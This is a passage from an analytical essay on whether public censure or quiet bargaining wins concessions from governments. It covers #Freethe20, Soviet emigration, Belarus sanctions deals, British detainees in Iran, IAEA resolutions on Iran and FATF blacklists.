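Officials did not choose the women at random, and may have favoured countries where the United States was freer to apply pressure. Some embassies objected to including their host countries, and Bahraini women were probably left out because American forces in the Gulf depend on Bahrain. The officials whom Myrick and Weinstein interviewed denied looking for easy cases, or "low-hanging fruit", as one put it. They wanted a mixture of regions and of famous and obscure prisoners.

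The list of names allows a rough check. Egypt, Eritrea, Russia, Syria and Uzbekistan each had both featured and unfeatured women in custody at the launch. Four of the five featured women went free, compared with two of the seven others. The choice of country cannot explain that difference, but the numbers are tiny, and three of the seven were in Syria during its civil war.

The Amnesty group differs from the featured women in more obvious ways. Amnesty had reported fears of torture for 75 percent of its group and 26 percent of the featured women, and fears of execution for 39 percent of its group and none of the featured women. Leaving out the death penalty cases reduces the unadjusted gap to 40 points. Myrick and Weinstein calculate that even a hidden difference between the groups three times as strong as the death penalty would leave a significant gap of 34 points.

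They struggled to think of a hidden difference that large. One possibility is the time each woman had left to serve, which they did not adjust for. Their main measure counts any release, including one at the end of a sentence. Bui Thi Minh Hang, a Vietnamese blogger, left prison in February 2017 after serving her full three-year sentence. She counts as a success for the campaign, but her release was not a concession. If officials tended to feature women with little time left, the campaign would look more effective than it was.

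Missing information may exaggerate the gap further. When the researchers could not find out what had happened to a woman in the Amnesty group whose sentence had not yet ended, they usually assumed she was still in prison. Reporters were less likely to miss the release of a woman the American government had made famous. Gruffydd-Jones avoided the problem of missing information by excluding people like Mao Yongfang.

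Even a genuine early release may have little to do with the campaign. Russia freed Nadiya Savchenko, a Ukrainian pilot, in 2016 in exchange for two Russian servicemen held by Ukraine. A later State Department campaign, Without Just Cause, featured three Nicaraguans, and AFP reported in 2023 that two of them had been freed. But President Daniel Ortega's government had expelled 222 political prisoners together, so being on the American list can hardly have been decisive.

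These problems probably inflate the estimated effect, and correcting for them could reduce it considerably, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 89 and 29 percent. The campaign probably helped free some of the women, though how many is unknown.

### Deadlock in Washington

Myrick and Weinstein first looked at whether the campaign had damaged the reputations of the governments holding the women, or prompted other countries and organisations to join in, as naming and shaming is supposed to do. They found little evidence of either. Press coverage and online searches for the women's names rose in September 2015, but coverage was back to normal by October. A month of extra articles is unlikely to have caused releases that took place over the next three years.

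Myrick and Weinstein also held ten long interviews with officials and campaigners who had worked closely on #Freethe20, and checked details of the cases with fifteen more current and former officials. They concluded from these that the campaign's most important target was the American government itself, and they describe the campaign as resolving "deadlock within the foreign policy bureaucracy".

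Before a public campaign begins, a diplomat who works on human rights may want to press for a prisoner's release, while colleagues responsible for trade, military bases or counterterrorism worry about upsetting a useful partner. Neither side can overrule the other, so diplomats include the prisoner's name in their talking points but offer no inducement for the release. Private diplomacy can continue this way for years and achieve little, much as the EU's dialogue with China did.

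Once the government has published the woman's name, her continued imprisonment becomes an embarrassment in Washington. Officials who want to act can point to that commitment and ask for something to bargain with, then privately make the other government a specific offer or threat. In the four-way division of pressure, a public, expressive campaign leads to private, coercive pressure. The campaign works mainly by raising p × c in the inequality, because the sender becomes more willing to use a penalty or withhold a benefit.

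Azerbaijan shows what such an inducement might look like. The campaign featured Leyla Yunus, a human rights activist who left prison in December 2015, and Khadija Ismayilova, an investigative journalist who left in May 2016. Between the two releases, President Ilham Aliyev travelled to Washington for a nuclear security summit. The United States can offer or withhold a place at such a meeting without making a public threat. The timing fits the theory, but it does not show that American officials attached a condition to the visit.

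In Vietnam, private diplomacy may have begun before the campaign. Secretary of State John Kerry visited in early August 2015, and Myrick and Weinstein accept that he may have raised prisoners' cases. Ta Phong Tan, another blogger, was freed in September, the month the campaign launched. Such a quick release suggests negotiations were already under way, in which case the campaign may have sped up the deal or merely coincided with it. Myrick and Weinstein's overall results change little when the Vietnamese cases are excluded.

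The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the featured women did better. The researchers first interviewed the officials closest to the campaign, who referred them to others, and people who ran a campaign have reason to think it mattered. The researchers did not interview officials from the governments that made the decisions. But the officials they did interview are well placed to describe arguments inside their own government, and the brevity of the press coverage is evidence against the main alternative explanation.

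### Using both methods

The two studies' findings on China conflict less than they seem to. Gruffydd-Jones found that by the 2010s, sentenced prisoners named by the State Department were less likely to be released early, yet all three Chinese women in #Freethe20 went free. However, Liu Xia was under house arrest without charge and Wang Yu, a lawyer, was in detention awaiting trial, so neither had been sentenced. Liu Xia was also released only in July 2018, a year after her husband, Liu Xiaobo, died, when Beijing had less reason to hold her.

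The studies suggest that publicity can win low-value concessions largely on its own if it comes early. Amnesty staff told Gruffydd-Jones that they see the same pattern, and they advise campaigners to start before sentencing. High-value concessions seem to require an inducement, usually something that another government can offer or withhold. Publicity can then help if it persuades that government to bargain seriously. A campaigner in Washington may therefore do more for a prisoner abroad by embarrassing American officials than by embarrassing the prisoner's jailers.

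Neither study directly compares publicity with private bargaining. American officials may have made serious private offers for some of the women they did not feature, but Myrick and Weinstein do not know for which women. Their comparison therefore supports adding a public campaign to private diplomacy, but it does not show that the campaign would have worked alone or that a determined government needed it.

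The deadlock mechanism also limits how far such a campaign can expand. Featuring twenty women gave them priority over other prisoners and other American interests. A government that featured two thousand prisoners would give none of them much priority. Officials also have a limited number of summit invitations and aid packages to bargain with, so they may have spent less effort on women outside the campaign. If so, part of the gap between the two groups reflects help that the other women lost.

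## What has quiet bargaining won from governments, and at what price?

Governments rarely disclose what they gave for a prisoner's freedom. In a few cases, though, archives, memoirs or the negotiators' announcements show what each side gave. Some of the best-known cases involve Soviet citizens who wanted to emigrate, political prisoners in Belarus and China, and Britons held in Iran.

### Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union

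In August 1972 Soviet visa offices began charging educated emigrants for their schooling. This "education tax" fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel. According to the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, it ranged from 4,500 to 12,000 roubles, and holders of higher degrees owed more. A young engineer earned 100 to 120 roubles a month.

Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to an American trade bill. It made free emigration a key condition for restoring certain economic benefits to communist countries (Pregelj, 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*). The Soviet Union wanted normal tariffs, known as most-favoured-nation status, and American credit. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger opposed the amendment, arguing that it would damage relations and reduce emigration.

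Jackson formally introduced his amendment on 16 March 1973, with about three quarters of the Senate behind him. Four days later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, raised the matter in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Surviving minutes show him complaining that the emigration tax was obstructing his American policy for very little money, since by his figures about 1,300 people had paid some six million roubles. He wanted to stop applying the law without repealing it, and he wanted officials told orally because they "might blurt out that these are tactical steps". The authorities never resumed collecting the tax.

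The minutes are unusually good evidence because they record the government's own reasons. The threat was public, but the government gave way quietly and did not repeal the law, so it lost less face. Private diplomacy also played a part. Brezhnev told his colleagues that Kissinger had asked the Soviet ambassador to "help us out somehow", since Nixon could not get the trade bill through Congress. Kissinger could make this request because Jackson was publicly making a threat that Kissinger did not control.

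The effect on the number of emigrants is harder to establish. The counts come from US government papers in the Reagan Library for the years to 1975, reports by the news agency JTA for most later years, and the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* for the last two. Counts for some years differ by a few thousand.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Year | Jewish emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | 1981 | 9,400 |
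| 1971 | 14,300 | 1982 | 2,700 |
| 1972 | 31,300 | 1983 | 1,300 |
| 1973 | 34,800 | 1984 | 900 |
| 1974 | 20,200 | 1985 | 1,100 |
| 1975 | 13,200 | 1986 | 900 |
| 1976 | 14,000 | 1987 | 8,200 |
| 1977 | 16,700 | 1988 | 19,000 |
| 1978 | 29,000 | 1989 | 71,200 |
| 1979 | 51,300 | 1990 | 213,000 |
| 1980 | under 22,000 | 1991 | 179,700 |

According to JTA, supporters of Jackson's amendment pointed out that only 8,975 people left the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1970, when Jewish organisations relied on quiet diplomacy. But the big increase came in 1971, before Jackson proposed the amendment. The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration* attributes that increase to Brezhnev's wish for better relations with the West. It credits the amendment with a smaller increase in 1973, when Moscow issued 35,000 visas hoping to stall the amendment in Congress.

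Kissinger then tried to turn the threat into a deal. He negotiated with Jackson and the Soviet ambassador, and in October 1974 he and Jackson exchanged letters on what Moscow would do in return for trade benefits. In his letter, now in the Ford Library, Jackson set a minimum standard of 60,000 visas a year. Once the letters were public, Kissinger warned senators that Moscow would immediately repudiate any claim that a formal agreement existed, JTA reported.

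He did not tell them that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already written to him denying that Moscow had given any assurances. The Soviet news agency published Gromyko's letter five days after the Senate passed the trade bill, according to JTA. In January 1975 the Soviet government rejected the terms, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the American diplomatic record.

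Either the publicity or a simultaneous cut in the inducement could have ended this private bargain. A separate amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson III limited American credits to $300 million, when Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion. Emigration had also fallen by about two fifths in 1974, before either amendment became law.

The Jackson-Vanik amendment remained in force while annual emigration varied between 900 and 213,000, so the law alone explains little of that variation. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* argues that emigration rose whenever Moscow wanted American trade benefits, as in 1978–79 and 1989–91. Others link emigration to overall relations between the superpowers, but it more than tripled between 1976 and 1979 as those relations worsened. The final surge came as Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening many kinds of controls. The threat of the amendment clearly helped to end the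 education tax. It is uncertain whether the law later increased emigration.

### Reagan's promise not to boast

In 1978, members of two Pentecostal families from Siberia rushed into the American embassy in Moscow and refused to leave. They wanted to emigrate so they could worship freely, and they lived in the embassy for nearly five years.

On 15 February 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz took Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, to see President Reagan. According to Shultz's account, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a White House car collected the two men from a basement garage and drove them to a little-watched gate so that reporters would not notice. Reagan raised the Pentecostals' case and said he would not claim credit if the Soviet government resolved it.

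American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* dates the Soviet reply to 28 February. In it, the Soviets hinted that the Pentecostals could eventually emigrate if they first left the embassy and went home. Shultz later recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) that he had warned Reagan that a lawyer "could drive a truck through the holes in this memo", but they took the risk. Shultz summarised the deal as "we'll let them go if you don't crow". By 18 July both families were out of the Soviet Union, and about 60 people, including relatives, eventually left.

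American officials took the promise seriously. In memos held in the Reagan Library's *Pentecostals* file, they advised the White House to say only that it was pleased, and to deflect requests for the families to meet the president. They feared that boasting would endanger their efforts for others, including the jailed Jewish activist Anatoly Shcharansky. When Senator Dan Quayle asked Reagan to receive the families, officials recommended against it. Reagan kept quiet only about this case, and in March 1983 he publicly called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

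The Soviet government seems to have received no money or trade benefit. Letting 60 people go did little damage to its policy, and the promise of silence made yielding less embarrassing. But that promise may have worked only because of the years of publicity before it. Reagan told Dobrynin that the families were like "a big neon sign in Moscow" advertising how badly the government treated people. Letting them leave would end that exposure.

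The concession to the families lasted because Moscow could not easily take it back, but it did not extend to Soviet policy. Jewish emigration fell to 1,300 that year and 900 the next. Moscow freed Shcharansky in 1986, and JTA reported that the Soviet government made gestures in such prominent cases while letting only 914 Jews emigrate that year.

Shultz thought both governments had learned from the episode that the other would keep even a vague promise. But he had helped design the deal, and any trust it created did not stop the Soviet delegation from walking out of arms talks when American missiles arrived in Europe that autumn.

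### Sanctions relief for prisoners in Belarus

Belarus is a recent and much larger test of quiet bargaining. Alexander Lukashenko, its president since 1994, jailed thousands of opponents after a disputed election in 2020. Western governments imposed sanctions for this and for his help with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From 2025 the Trump administration's envoys negotiated directly with him and offered relief from American sanctions, while the European Union kept its sanctions and continued to condemn him.

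The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, reports the number freed in each 2025 deal. The terms for 2026 come from Newsmax's *Belarus Releases 250 Prisoners in Deal With US to Lift Some Sanctions* (2026) and the Kyiv Independent's *Belarus releases 25 political prisoners in exchange for US easing sanctions* (2026).

| Date | Prisoners freed | What Belarus received |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 14 | A visit from a US envoy |
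| September 2025 | 52 | Relief for the state airline |
| December 2025 | 123 | Relief for the potash industry |
| March 2026 | 250 | Relief for two state banks, the finance ministry and the main potash producers |
| September 2026 | 25 | Relief for a paint manufacturer and a state wood and paper group |

Although the talks were private, the American envoy, John Coale, announced the September 2026 releases on social media with "25 prisoners are free today!" Lukashenko had little reason to object. A bargain with Washington makes him look like a statesman after years of isolation, and Trump telephoned him after one of the releases in 2025. Yielding in public may therefore have hurt him very little, or even helped him. These deals are evidence that inducements work, but only weak evidence that secrecy does.

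Lukashenko also seems to demand more for some prisoners than for others. In September 2025, a Polish deputy defence minister said Belarus was keeping the journalist Andrzej Poczobut to trade for bigger concessions (Brussels Signal, 2025). Poczobut was freed in April 2026 in a swap with Poland that released ten people in total. Studies of Chinese prisoners could only infer from the outcome how much the government valued each one, whereas the Polish minister had identified Poczobut as high-value seven months before his release.

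### Counting the people who replaced them

EUAA's figures imply that Belarus freed about 390 political prisoners in 2025. But Kyiv Post's *Belarus Jailed 500 New Political Prisoners Last Year Despite US-Brokered Releases* reports some 500 new ones that year, and quotes an opposition adviser's figure of 1,254 people sentenced on political charges. Some of the 500 may have been arrested earlier, with their arrests coming to light only in 2025. Even so, the deals do not appear to have freed all of Belarus's political prisoners that year.

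The count for 2026 is better. The human rights group Viasna counted 1,131 political prisoners in Belarus on 31 December 2025 (Poland Insight, 2026) and 889 by the end of August 2026. The drop of 242 is about the size of the March release, so new cases roughly equalled all other departures from the list. The American deals therefore reduced the total by about a fifth while arrests continued.

Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the exiled opposition leader, told the Associated Press that Lukashenko treats people as "bargaining chips" he can trade and replace (Los Angeles Times, *Belarus frees 25 prisoners in exchange for the U.S. lifting some sanctions*, 2026). The figures fit her description but do not prove that he arrests people to trade them. His police detained tens of thousands after the 2020 election, years before anyone offered sanctions relief, and he has other reasons to jail critics.

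Reform.news' *Mass Pardons And Forced Expulsions* reports that the authorities also forced 189 freed political prisoners out of the country in 2025. Mikalai Statkevich, an opposition politician, refused to leave and stayed in detention. Exile makes a release less of a concession, since the government still gets rid of an opponent. The March 2026 deal was better in this respect. A later update to Human Rights Watch (2025) says that Belarus immediately deported 15 of the 250, and that others apparently stayed.

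### Whose sanctions did the work?

Washington traded away its own sanctions, so it did not need the European ones to have something to offer. European sanctions may still have made the American offer more attractive by leaving Lukashenko with fewer alternatives. They could also make it less valuable, because landlocked Belarus used to export much of its potash through the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda, and permission to deal with Americans is worth less while that route stays closed.

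Both sets of sanctions had been in place for years before releases became frequent. Belarus freed 227 political prisoners in the second half of 2024, before Trump took office and before the first of these deals. Lukashenko was apparently already looking for a way out of isolation. European pressure and a wish to depend less on Russia are both plausible reasons. The record so far doesn't show which mattered more, because the EU has never lifted its sanctions to see whether he would lose interest in bargaining.

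The EU can also use its sanctions to bargain for larger concessions. Siarhei Tsikhanouski, Tsikhanouskaya's husband, spent five years in prison before his release in June 2025. He argued in The Star's *Don't relax pressure on Lukashenko, freed Belarus dissident tells the West* (2025) that the West should ease sanctions only if Lukashenko stopped jailing people and agreed to political reforms. According to bne IntelliNews, Tsikhanouskaya lobbied for pressure to secure a general amnesty, while others in the opposition thought case-by-case deals would free people sooner.

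If the United States trades sanctions relief for prisoner releases while the EU holds out for reform, the two policies could complement each other, but only if Washington keeps some sanctions in place. In March 2026 Coale said he expected Belarus to free all remaining political prisoners by the end of the year, and the United States would then lift every sanction it had imposed over the 2020 crackdown, according to a Reuters report relayed by humanrightsdefenders.blog. He had also urged Lukashenko to halt further arrests. In mid-September, 887 people were still in prison.

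Private diplomacy has worked in Belarus without any announced concession in return, but on a small scale. A court sentenced Natallia Hersche, a Swiss-Belarusian citizen, to two and a half years in prison after a protest in 2020. The Swiss ambassador visited her regularly, and she went home after 17 months. Swissinfo's *Behind the scenes* reports that the Swiss government credited its diplomacy. Nobody outside the talks knows whether it offered anything in return.

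### When the talks themselves become the reward

The European Union's confidential human rights dialogue with China, in which Kinzelbach found only tactical concessions, is the best documented failure of quiet diplomacy. The EU attached no inducement to its complaints, while China used the talks to secure European silence at the UN Commission on Human Rights. China broke off the dialogue in 1996 after European governments sponsored a critical resolution at the Commission. The talks resumed late in 1997, after those governments had failed to unite behind another resolution, and in 1998 the EU decided not to sponsor one at all.

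Switzerland had a similar experience. Beijing suspended its dialogue with the Swiss in 2019 after they supported a UN demand to close the internment camps in Xinjiang. When the talks restarted in 2023, China insisted on excluding non-governmental organisations, and another confidential round in February 2025 ended without a joint declaration. Thomas Borer, a former Swiss ambassador to Germany, told Swissinfo that such talks can win one person's release or an organisation's access, but that the repression "remains intact".

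Yu (2026), in *The Dangerous Delusion of Quiet Diplomacy with China*, a commentary for the conservative Hudson Institute, attacks the advice that American leaders should avoid embarrassing Beijing, trust private assurances and keep talking behind closed doors. He writes that few doctrines have produced "so much credulity with so little to show for it".

The best reply to him is the early success of prisoner lists like those of Kamm's Dui Hua Foundation. An official who receives a private question about a prisoner can review the case without appearing to obey a foreigner.

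But the lists became less effective once China no longer needed trade favours, which suggests a narrower criticism than Yu's. Private requests worked when Beijing wanted something from the country making them. Once it did not, neither regular meetings nor American publicity made up for the lost leverage.

### British detainees in Iran

Iran arrested Nazanin Zaghari-Ratcliffe, a British-Iranian charity worker, at Tehran airport in April 2016 as she was about to fly home with her young daughter. A court sentenced her to five years in prison for allegedly plotting against the government. The Foreign Office preferred to handle the case quietly and advised her husband, Richard Ratcliffe, against publicity. He went public after about a month and later held two hunger strikes, the second outside the Foreign Office.

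Iran had a grievance against Britain that predated Nazanin Zaghari-Ratcliffe's arrest by decades. The Shah's government paid Britain for tanks in the 1970s, but Britain never delivered most of them after the 1979 revolution. In March 2022 Britain paid Iran £393.8 million to settle the debt, and Zaghari-Ratcliffe flew home the same day with Anoosheh Ashoori, another British-Iranian. British ministers maintained that the debt and the detentions were separate matters, resolved in parallel.

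The timing makes it unlikely that the payment was incidental. If it was decisive, neither the Foreign Office's discretion nor the campaign freed her directly. The campaign may still have helped by making delay embarrassing for the British government, much as #Freethe20 seems to have influenced mainly the US government. Talks on reviving the Iran nuclear deal were also close to a conclusion that month, which gave Tehran another reason to improve relations.

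Publicity had its dangers too. In November 2017 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told a parliamentary committee that Nazanin Zaghari-Ratcliffe, who was imprisoned in Iran, had been "teaching people journalism", when she had been on holiday. An Iranian court summoned her within days, and Iranian officials cited his words as evidence against her. The remark was a minister's mistake rather than part of a campaign, but it gave her captors material they would not have had if he had said nothing.

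Families of detainees complained that official silence had lasted too long, and the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee agreed in its 2023 report, *Stolen Years*. The silence protected the officials responsible. While ministers denied any connection between Britain's debt to Iran and the prisoners, Parliament could not properly ask why Britain had not paid in 2016, or whether paying then would have spared Nazanin Zaghari-Ratcliffe six years of detention.

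The deal did not free everyone or end the practice. Morad Tahbaz, who has British, American and Iranian citizenship, left prison on the day the others flew home but was soon back in custody. He left Iran in September 2023 as part of an American deal. In January 2025 Iran arrested a British couple, Craig and Lindsay Foreman, who were crossing the country by motorcycle.

### Why paying may lead to more arrests

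The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Prisoner Exchanges and Hostage Diplomacy in US Foreign Policy* defines hostage diplomacy as deliberately using people, often foreign nationals, as pawns in international disputes. It reports that the United States finally won the release of Tahbaz and four other Americans by freeing five Iranians and unblocking $6 billion of Iranian oil money in South Korea. Qatar took charge of the money to ensure that Iran spent it on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods.

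A government that takes hostages for gain will arrest someone when

q × R > k

where R is the price it hopes to get, q is the chance of getting it, and k is what the arrest will cost it in penalties and lost business. This is a simplification, since a government may also jail people because it fears them. Suppose R is 10 and q is 0.5. The arrest is worthwhile unless k is more than 5. If a successful deal persuades the government that q is really 0.8, the penalty must exceed 8 to deter the next arrest.

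Other governments can also try to reduce q by refusing to pay, but few can keep refusing while their own citizens are in prison. Brian Jenkins, who has worked on hostage negotiations for more than fifty years, writes in RAND's *Domestic Politics Have Always Affected Hostage Deals* (2024) that there is always a quid pro quo, even if a third country provides it. The alternative is to raise k. When President Biden completed the 2023 exchange with Iran, he also imposed new sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and a former Iranian president for their part in wrongful detentions. It is doubtful that these sanctions came close to offsetting Iran's access to $6 billion.

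There is little good evidence that payments cause later arrests, and the clearest comes from terrorist groups. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes a 2012 letter in which an al-Qaeda commander called kidnapping "a profitable trade", and estimates that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had earned at least $125 million from ransoms since 2008, mostly from European governments. The Foremans' arrest is consistent with the idea that payments encourage arrests but does little to confirm it, because Iran was detaining foreigners long before Britain paid its debt.

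Publicity can make this problem worse. Foreign attention makes it more embarrassing to keep holding an ordinary political prisoner, but when the prisoner is a hostage, it shows the captor how badly the other side wants the person back. Jenkins argues that campaigns like the one for Brittney Griner, the American basketball player whom Russia arrested in 2022, can give foreign adversaries more leverage in later negotiations. In the earlier inequality, v then includes the better terms the captor might get by waiting, so publicity can raise v as well as the harm it would suffer from exposure. The case for keeping quiet is therefore stronger when the captor wants a ransom than when it wants to silence a critic.

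Governments can disclose the terms of a deal once the prisoner is home. Roger Carstens, the American envoy for hostages under Biden, argued for confidentiality because deals are fragile and can collapse if details come out too soon. That is a reason to keep the talks secret, but not to hide the price afterwards. The Biden administration announced the main terms of the Iranian exchange, and Senator Tom Cotton denounced them as a ransom. American voters could therefore debate the $6 billion, whereas British ministers never openly admitted that their payment had bought anything.

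## What happens when an international body issues the censure?

Campaigners and governments usually decide case by case whether to condemn somebody. Some international bodies instead follow a written procedure that sets out how they identify a violator, what happens to it next and how it can get the censure lifted. Four such procedures differ greatly in what follows the censure.

| Subject | Who names the violator | What may follow | How the violator ends it |
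|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspection | A board of 35 states | Referral to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action | By satisfying the inspectors and the board |
| Money laundering | A group of about 40 members | Foreign banks charge more, delay payments or withdraw | By fixing a published list of faults |
| Human trafficking | The US State Department | A low public grade and, occasionally, loss of American aid | By earning a better grade the next year |
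| Trade | One government, then a panel of judges | A public ruling and possible retaliation | By settling or changing the policy |

### Nuclear inspectors and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors can pass a resolution criticising a state that fails to cooperate, and can report that state to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused.

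The Council suspended those sanctions under a 2015 deal that limited how far Iran could enrich uranium, or raise its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The deal capped that share at 3.67 percent, which is enough for power stations, whereas weapons need about 90 percent. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

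The IAEA's board began criticising Iran again in 2020, at first over uranium traces at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The IAEA publishes a list of these resolutions. The vote counts below exclude abstentions.

| Resolution | Votes for and against | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 25–2 | Agreed in August to let inspectors into two disputed sites |
| June 2022 | 30–2 | Removed 27 surveillance cameras and added advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
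| November 2022 | 26–2 | Began enriching to 60 percent at a second plant, Fordow |
| June 2024 | 20–2 | Installed more advanced centrifuges |
| November 2024 | 19–3 | Ordered more advanced centrifuges into operation |
| June 2025 | 19–3 | Announced a new enrichment site; Israel attacked Iran the next day |
| November 2025 | 19–3 | Cancelled an agreement on inspecting bombed sites |
| June 2026 | 21–3 | Condemned the resolution and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
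| September 2026 | 23–3 | Offered inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic deal |

Only the first resolution preceded a clear concession, and Iran had another reason to make it. In August 2020 the United States was trying to restore all UN sanctions, and Iran needed other governments to oppose the move. Most later resolutions preceded an escalation, often within days.

### Did the resolutions cause the escalation?

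Iran took its biggest steps between June 2020 and June 2022, when the board passed no critical resolution. It raised its enrichment to 20 percent soon after the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and to 60 percent in April 2021, days after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, Natanz. In February 2021 it also stopped the extra monitoring that the 2015 deal required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. American sanctions gave Iran a further motive throughout, since it could trade a larger programme for relief.

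The board's votes also pose a selection problem, because they come when Iran is already refusing to cooperate. And Iran may hold back steps it has already prepared so that it can announce them as retaliation. In June 2025, the board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years. Iran said the same day that it would set up an enrichment site "in a secure location", according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran* (2025). Kelsey Davenport, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, raised the possibility that Iran had already built the site. She called the overall response "measured" in The Nightly's *Iran not complying with nuclear obligations, UN watchdog says*.

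The best evidence that a resolution did harm comes from November 2024. *Iran Activates Centrifuges After IAEA Rebuke* (Davenport, 2024) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, visited Tehran on 14 and 15 November and proposed that Iran stop adding to its stock of 60 percent uranium. On 16 November inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps toward doing so. The United States, Britain, France and Germany still pressed for a critical resolution, which the board passed on 21 November. Iran, which had warned that it would respond at once, ordered more centrifuges into operation.

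The four governments had a case for going ahead. Their resolution concerned undeclared uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad, and they had seen no progress on that issue since June. Iran could also reverse the freeze at any time. But Iran had just made a concession in private talks, and the board censured it anyway. Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium then grew from about 182 kilograms in late October to about 409 in mid-May. The vote can't account for all of that growth, because Trump had just won re-election and Israel had bombed Iran in October. But the vote probably ended the board's chance to find out whether the freeze would last.

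After June 2025, the war explains Iran's conduct toward the agency better than the resolutions do. Israel attacked on 13 June, the United States joined nine days later, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has questioned whether the agency's resolutions provide political cover for such attacks, according to the Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The timing suggests a link between the vote and the attack, but Israel must have planned an operation of that size long before the vote.

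*IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) attributes Iran's cancellation of the inspection agreement in November 2025 to the board's vote. But the agreement had been in doubt since September, when Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions. Inspectors have since lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. The earlier estimate, repeated in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

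In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the second time. Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any action, so the Arms Control Association thinks action is unlikely. The old UN sanctions were already back in force, so the Council had less left to threaten. Iran's ambassador said the bombing had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", while its president offered inspections as part of a broader agreement.

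The size of the majority made no visible difference to Iran's behaviour. Iran removed the cameras after the largest majority, in June 2022. Nine votes are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that a larger majority makes Iran more likely either to yield or to harden its position.

### The Oman channel

Private talks with Iran had gone much better a decade earlier. American and Iranian officials first met secretly in Oman in July 2012, and William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there in March 2013. The talks sped up after Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to ease Iran's isolation, became president that August. For most of this time the two governments hid the meetings even from the other powers negotiating with Iran.

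Iran and six powers announced an interim agreement in Geneva on 24 November 2013. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5 percent, dilute or convert its 20 percent uranium, stop installing centrifuges and admit inspectors to its main plants daily. In return, it received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion. The Americans had indicated in Oman that they might accept a limited enrichment programme, which would have been hard to offer first in public, with Congress watching. The IAEA lists no board resolution on Iran between 2012 and December 2015, so the board was not censuring Iran when the talks made the most progress.

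The secrecy probably helped both sides explore terms that their domestic critics would have attacked. But Iran also had a great deal to gain from a deal, because American and European sanctions had roughly halved its oil exports. The UN sanctions that followed the board's 2006 report had helped build that pressure. Over the same years Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000, so censure and sanctions did not stop the programme without an offer. The Oman talks used existing public pressure to reach a bargain, much as Kissinger tried to do with Jackson's amendment.

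The bargain also caused trouble with those left out of it. France objected to a draft early in November, and the negotiators had to meet again to change it. The later 2015 agreement lasted only until an American president who opposed it took office.

### A blacklist that works through banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing but cannot make them legally binding. Its evaluators rate each country's laws, and a country with too many failing marks gets some time to improve before the FATF names it publicly. The current lists date from February 2010 and describe the faults each country must correct to be removed.

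Julia Morse, a political scientist, explained in a talk at UCLA how such a list can harm a country. Regulators require banks to know who their customers are and to check risky ones more closely. Fines for poor controls came to almost $2 billion in 2021. Banks have no obvious way to measure a whole country's risk, so they include the FATF's list in their calculations. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. The country's own banks then ask their government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do.

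Nobody has to vote for this penalty, because banks impose it on their own to avoid fines. This spares the FATF's members the political trouble of punishing another state. The FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, and most of the countries it lists appear under a bland heading about improving global compliance.

In 2009, according to Morse, about 20 percent of the countries that the FATF would never list had strong laws against terrorist financing, while none of the countries it would later list did. Five years after being listed, almost every country had such a law, compared with around 25 percent of unlisted countries after a similar period. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, acted more slowly than some listed countries. The countries for which cross-border banking mattered most moved fastest.

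The FATF lists the countries with the weakest laws, so the two groups differed from the start. Listed countries had more obvious gaps to close, and they had to close them to be removed from the list. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 25 percent and nearly 100 percent, especially since governments with weak laws had presumably been less interested in the subject.

Researchers disagree about whether banks punish listed countries. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved resources away from them. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks hardly changed at first but dropped sharply when the FATF threatened a more serious listing. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report results that cast doubt on this explanation.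 Banks consult many other lists and can buy information about individual clients, so they may learn little they need from a country's listing.

If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, governments changed their laws to avoid a loss that was mostly imaginary. That is possible, since a target responds to the penalty it expects. The list could then lose its influence if governments eventually learned that little happens to those who ignore it.

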